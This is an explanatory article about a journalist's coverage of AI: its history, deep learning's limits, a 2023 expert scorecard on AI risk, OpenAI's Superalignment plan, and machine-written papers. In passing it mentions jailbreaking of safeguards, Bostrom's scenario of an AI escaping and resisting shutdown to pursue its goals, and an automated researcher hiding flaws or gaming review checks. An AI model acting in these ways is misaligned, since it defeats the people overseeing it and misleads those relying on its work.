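The overview is a history of two rival ideas about how to make machines intelligent. Strickland begins with the summer of 1956, when mathematicians and computer scientists met for about eight weeks at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his proposal for the workshop, wanted to explore whether people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

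One camp of AI researchers, the symbolists, wrote down knowledge as facts and rules, and a program used logic to draw conclusions from them. Two leading symbolists, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, argued that enough structured facts would eventually produce broad intelligence. The biggest test of this idea was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a machine common sense. By 2017 his team had entered 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, but Strickland judged Cyc nowhere near general intelligence.

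The other camp, the connectionists, built artificial neural networks, which work out their own rules from examples. The first was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron at Cornell, with 400 light sensors feeding about 1,000 artificial neurons that produced a single output. Later networks had many layers, which is why the approach is called deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained them with back-propagation, in which the program measures the error in the network's guess, then works backward through the layers, adjusting each connection to reduce the error.

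Strickland attributes the two camps' changing fortunes mostly to money and equipment. Expert systems, rule-based programs for fields such as law and medicine, sold well in the early 1980s. But they needed special hardware, and the market crashed when cheap desktop computers arrived. Those computers let connectionists run bigger networks, but the connectionists still lacked data until the web filled with text and pictures. Graphics chips made for video games gave them a new source of computing power.

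These came together in 2012 at ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted more than a million pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a neural network by Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky, had an error rate of 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. A year later, almost every entrant used neural networks. By 2017, many error rates had fallen to 5 percent, and the organizers ended the contest.

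This history is meant to show a pattern of boom and bust, with "AI winters" in the 1970s and the late 1980s when funding dried up. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, disputes the first winter. According to the column, AI faced prominent skeptics from the late 1960s onward, but its research community grew steadily through the 1970s, and the only real winter followed the bubble of the 1980s. The first account is about funding and the second is about the size of the field, and some government money could have dried up while the field grew. Still, if there was only one winter, the "cycle" in the overview's subtitle is based on a single crash, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

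### What deep learning couldn't do

Strickland wrote that many experts were wondering whether AI was reaching its limits. She and the other contributors described several.

Strickland cites an OpenAI analysis which found that the computing power used to train the biggest AI systems doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. At the newer rate, it grows about 130-fold in two years instead of doubling. Thompson and his colleagues called this unsustainable, and Strickland concluded that researchers had to move beyond the established ways of building these systems.

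Choi's first example of brittleness, as reproduced in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln teaching slides *7 Revealing Ways AIs Fail*, is a picture of a school bus lying on its side. In a 2018 study, leading AI systems that recognized the upright bus failed on average 97 percent of the time when researchers rotated it. Stickers on a stop sign could also make an AI misread the sign.

The U.S. Army was wary of deep-learning systems because their reasoning was hidden from users. Strickland saw promise in hybrids that use neural networks to perceive and rules to reason, so that users can see how the system reached its conclusion. OpenAI's robotic hand, which solved a Rubik's cube, combined neural networks with rules.

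Strickland called it "laughable" to imagine asking one of the Army's road-clearing robots for a cup of coffee, because deep-learning systems "can't generalize their abilities from one task to another." Learning a new task usually erased the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, because the new training changed the same connections that stored the earlier skill. A toddler, by contrast, learns from little data by acting and correcting its understanding of the world.

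The claim about narrowness has held up worst. A single large language model can now write software, translate, solve mathematical problems and answer medical questions. Developers have mostly worked around catastrophic forgetting rather than cured it. They train one model on a huge mixture of material at once, and users can then explain a new task in the prompt, which changes none of the model's connections. There were already signs of this in 2021. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, could pick up simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The overview omits GPT-3, which is a serious gap in an article about whether deep learning could become more flexible, although few people at the time expected the approach to go so far.

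AI advanced without a break from established methods, as companies mostly kept building larger neural networks and paid for the computing. Cost therefore remains a problem, and Spectrum still covers it. IEEE's summaries of the magazine's 2026 issues include a feature on the engineering of the world's biggest data center and another on the shortage of memory chips. Efficiency has also improved, and the December 2025 issue had an article on language models that fit on a laptop.

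Current AI systems are less brittle than earlier ones. They handle odd camera angles much better, but carefully worded prompts can still bypass a language model's safeguards. This technique, called jailbreaking, was a subject of the August 2026 issue. Language models also remain largely opaque, and training them still takes far more text than any child hears.

Strickland's forecast was more cautious than the warnings she collected, and it has held up better. She thought another AI winter was possible but saw "scant evidence" of a fizzle, because companies were already making money from AI and wouldn't go back. She left open whether researchers would adapt deep learning or need something new. So far, adapting it has been enough to overcome the limit she described most vividly.

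### The state of AI in a dozen graphs

Some of her most regular writing on AI isn't included in the byline count. Every year Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the AI Index, a report of several hundred pages on research, technical performance, investment, jobs, policy and public opinion. Strickland picks 10 to 15 of its graphs and writes a short explanation of each. She wrote these articles for 2021 through 2025, including "15 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2024."

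The format is useful to readers who will never open the full report, but it depends on Stanford's data, and comparing one year's article with the next can mislead. For example, Stanford reported that worldwide private investment in AI fell 26.7 percent in 2022, but the totals published in successive editions differ by less than 2 percent: $93.5 billion for 2021 in the 2022 Index and $91.9 billion for 2022 in the 2023 Index. Stanford had raised its estimate for 2021 to about $125 billion in the meantime. Investment fell again in 2023, from a revised figure of about $103 billion to about $96 billion, though the new total was higher than the $91.9 billion published a year earlier. To follow a trend, it's safer to use a single graph from the latest edition than to combine numbers from several.

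The June 2026 print issue also had an article on the state of AI in 2026, according to IEEE. It is probably the next in her series, because the wording matches her earlier titles, but the summary doesn't include an author, so it is unclear whether she wrote or edited it.

### Features and the AI beat

Harry Goldstein, Spectrum's editor in chief, called Strickland "features and AI beat editor" in his editor's note for the November 2026 issue, Goldstein (2026), *Guarding the Gates of Knowledge*. Her job title covers both features, which are the magazine's long articles, and AI as a subject. The note also describes how she divides her time.

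Benjamin Skuse, a freelance writer with a doctorate in applied mathematics, wrote the issue's feature on machine-written scientific papers. Strickland explained to Goldstein how Skuse had approached it and what had surprised him, as the feature's editor would. For the same issue she interviewed Ellia Lebleu, who helped found a volunteer group that removes AI-generated material from Wikipedia. The interview ran in "Five Questions," a short format she had already used with Joy Buolamwini in January 2024, on why AI should "move slow and fix things," and with Siim Sikkut in July 2025, on Estonia's plan to bring chatbots into classrooms.

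## Reporting on AI risk and alignment

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Strickland and her colleague Glenn Zorpette sorted 22 well-known thinkers by what they expected from AI. IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse Scorecard* (2023) covers whether large language models such as GPT-4 would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with a flexible, human-level intellect, and whether an AGI would wreak "civilizational havoc".

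Strickland and Zorpette relied on the experts' public statements in news articles, social media and books rather than a questionnaire. They summarized each person's beliefs and assigned a yes, no or maybe. They said they had used their "best judgment," and they invited any of the 22 who felt misrepresented to tell them.

The public had only just begun to pay attention to the subject. In March many worried experts had signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause "giant AI experiments" for six months. Strickland and Zorpette note that the letter did not lead to a pause but made AI safety "a water cooler conversation." At the end of May an overlapping group of academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of "extinction from AI." Someone who had seen only those two documents could easily have thought the experts agreed.

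Eight of the 22 AI experts believed that language models could lead to AGI, and four believed that AGI could lead to doomsday, according to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*. The two answers are largely independent, since an expert can think language models won't lead to AGI and still fear whatever replaces them.

### What the experts disagreed about

The scorecard's most opposed views on language models come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory. Yudkowsky took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent, while Brooks thought AGI was no closer than it had been 30 years earlier. Brooks's view has held up poorly, given what GPT-4's successors can do.

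The introduction contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's views on AI catastrophe with those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Long before GPT-4, Bostrom had argued that an AGI far more capable than people would probably find ways to escape the digital world and destroy civilization. LeCun rejected such scenarios as "sci-fi twaddle," in Strickland and Zorpette's words.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could come to treat people as obstacles. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador replied to fears of this kind in *Scientific American* in 2019. They argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine without that history would have no such urge.

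LeCun's argument works against a machine that wants to rule, but less well against Bostrom's machine, which has some other goal and takes power only because power is useful for reaching it. So the dispute is largely about whether seeking power requires a special drive or follows from pursuing goals in general. The scorecard records only a yes and a no, so readers can see that the two men disagree but not that this is the point to examine.

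The three possible answers also don't show how likely each expert thought a catastrophe was. Somebody who puts the chance at 10 percent could reasonably fall under "no" or "maybe," but would want far stronger precautions than somebody who puts it near zero. The totals don't measure opinion in the field either, because Strickland and Zorpette chose people for their prominence. They apologized in advance for leaving out anybody's "favorite AI pundit."

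This format is least accurate for a third group, whom the introduction places between the doomsayers and the scoffers. These researchers worried that AI would disrupt employment, worsen society's biases and spread propaganda and deepfakes on a massive scale. "Worrisome? Yes, extremely so. Apocalyptic? No," Strickland and Zorpette write. On the question about catastrophe, their answers look the same as those of people who think there is little to worry about. The difference is clear from the introduction but not from the count of four out of 22, which The Decoder reported.

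Still, the scorecard was useful in the summer of 2023 because it let engineers see at a glance that people who had thought about AI for decades disagreed about the basics, and gave them names to look up.

### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

Strickland also interviewed Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, whose job was to make AI systems follow human intentions. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It gave the team four years to solve alignment for AI smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the company's computing resources. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Leike on its podcast, called the project the best-resourced effort of its kind to date.

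The plan is best understood as a response to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, an earlier method that Leike had helped develop. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better, but it fails when the model writes a program too long for anyone to check or gives advice that only someone with more expertise could judge.

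Leike proposed having AI do much of the alignment research. He explained on episode 24 of the alignment podcast *AXRP* (2023) that the team would first figure out how to build a trustworthy AI that could do this research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

The plan looks circular, because the team would need a trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. That problem is partly eased because the first system would only have to match human researchers, so humans would have a fair chance of checking its work. Leike gave 80,000 Hours a more general reason for optimism, that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research.

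That is true of much of mathematics, where people can check proofs they could never have found, but it is less clear for alignment. A safety method can pass every test that researchers think of and still fail in a situation they didn't foresee. An automated researcher with bad aims would also have a motive to hide flaws in its work. Leike's plan therefore depended on how reliably people could find such flaws with help from other AI systems.

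Leike left in May 2024, accusing OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety and saying his team had struggled to get computing power, according to TIME's *Jan Leike*. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike went on to co-lead the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a rival company. He still works on tasks that humans find difficult to evaluate, according to his web page, *About me*.

### Ethics as well as alignment

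Strickland's SXSW biography lists AI ethics and AI alignment first among her interests. The two fields overlap, but their researchers have often competed for attention. People in AI ethics mostly study harm from existing systems, such as discrimination. Alignment researchers think more about systems that don't exist yet, and some of their critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting now.

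Strickland has covered both sides. She has written about early attempts to regulate AI, and two months before her SXSW session on 13 March 2024, she published an interview with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. Buolamwini is best known for a 2018 study, with Timnit Gebru, of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to about 35 percent of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. A company can measure and reduce an error rate like that without deciding whether Bostrom or LeCun is right.

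### Machine-written papers

By November 2026, Spectrum's publisher, IEEE, faced a more immediate problem from AI. *November 2026*, IEEE's notice of that month's issue, lists "AI's threat to publishing" among the issue's subjects (Costa, 2026). Benjamin Skuse's feature and Strickland's interview with Ellia Lebleu both deal with the flood of machine-written text.

Skuse had AI produce two papers and gave them to the journal IEEE Access to test its defenses. The first described research that nobody had done, and the second described computer experiments that an AI system had actually run. IEEE Access accepted neither. Checking software quickly found invented references in the first paper. The second paper's references were real, but too many were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. Jenny Mahoney, the journal's managing editor, also noticed nonsense in the second paper's figures that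 the software had missed.

In his editorial, Goldstein concludes that IEEE's human reviewers and checking programs currently keep pace with people who use free AI tools. Skuse's test gives only modest support for that. Mahoney had agreed to it in advance, so she knew the work was machine-written, and an editor handling a normal pile of submissions might have looked less closely at the figures. Strickland told Goldstein that Skuse had launched a paper "into the maw of the publishing engine," which makes it sound as if nobody was expecting it. 林 (2026) points out in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*, a Chinese-language news report, that there were only two papers and neither reached peer review. The test therefore shows little about what reviewers would have caught.

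The second paper is also relevant to Leike's claim about evaluation. The journal would have rejected it because of its references, and nobody has independently checked its results. Counting preprints is much easier than repeating an experiment. An AI system that learned to cite better sources and draw cleaner figures could pass these checks without improving its science.

Reviewers are already short of time. IEEE Access receives about 60,000 submissions a year and accepts around 12,000, each after at least two independent reviews. Since 2018, the average number of invitations it has to send to find reviewers for an article has risen by 50 percent. Skuse cites an estimate that 57 percent of academic articles published by 2025 showed detectable signs of language model use, up from 12 percent in 2023. He adds that using AI doesn't make a paper bad. But only about one in 40 of the papers with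 such signs formally disclosed it. IEEE Access requires authors to say which AI system they used and where.

Ivan Oransky, who cofounded Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, told Skuse that the problem predates AI. Scientists have long needed to publish steadily to keep their careers going, and some have bought fake papers from companies known as paper mills. Oransky called the pressure to publish the kindling, the paper mills the gasoline and AI the accelerant. If he is right, changing what universities reward will help more than better detection.

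Skuse's other sources disagreed about how much of science people should hand over to machines. Xiwen Su, who works for Analemma, the startup behind the AI system that did the second paper's research, expects machines to check statistics and reproducibility while people decide whether the research matters. Mahoney objected that people also have to ask whether they can trust and reproduce it. Neither is neutral, since Su's company was selling automated research and Mahoney works for a publisher. But Mahoney's question has to come first, because an interesting result doesn't matter if nobody can reproduce it.

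### Wikipedia's cleanup

Strickland's interview with Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI at the French research institute Inria, ran online on 21 October 2026. Lebleu's volunteer group, WikiProject AI Cleanup, began after she and other Wikipedia editors noticed strange new articles around December 2023. The articles repeated phrases such as "rich cultural heritage" and had sections titled "Why is this important?"

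Those were easy to spot. Lebleu told Strickland that the signs have since become subtler and that invented sources are now much rarer. More often, the AI cites a real source that doesn't support what it has written. This is harder to catch than the fake references in Skuse's first paper because somebody has to read the source. Another editor has built an AI tool to do this. Lebleu considers it a good first filter for obvious cases, but it can also make mistakes.

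English Wikipedia recently banned editors from generating articles with language models, and Strickland asked twice how well the ban was working. Lebleu has been measuring this with Pangram, which makes AI-detection software. The software flagged perhaps 20 percent of new articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15 or 16 percent in early 2026. It had flagged nothing in Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT, so Lebleu treats the figures as a conservative minimum. She would not call the drop a success, since newer models may be better at escaping detection.

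Strickland then asked what would happen if AI learned to write reliable Wikipedia articles. The prohibition began as an emergency measure against a flood of bad text, and that reason would disappear if AI text became reliable. Lebleu answered that the rule had since become partly philosophical, and that being human-written was now part of Wikipedia's identity. But she could imagine keeping the human-written encyclopedia and adding an AI-assisted option. She expected a "very strong symbiotic relationship" between Wikipedia and AI models.

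Strickland was gloomier than her interviewee. She told Goldstein that Wikipedia wants to remain a store of human-made information, but "who knows how long they'll be able to do that." He ended his editorial, published online on 1 November, with her reaction to the idea of AI systems writing for other AI systems. She said it felt crazy and that "we'll just get left out of the loop."

In this scenario, unlike those in the scorecard, nobody dies, but people lose their part in producing and judging knowledge. Some of the technology for that already exists. Analemma's system produced 166 papers in 417 hours earlier in 2026, and publishers use software to screen submissions. For now, people still make the final decision. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends that AI should never accept or reject a paper without an editor, 林 reports. Even under that rule, an editor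 facing 60,000 submissions a year may have little time to do more than approve what the software recommends.
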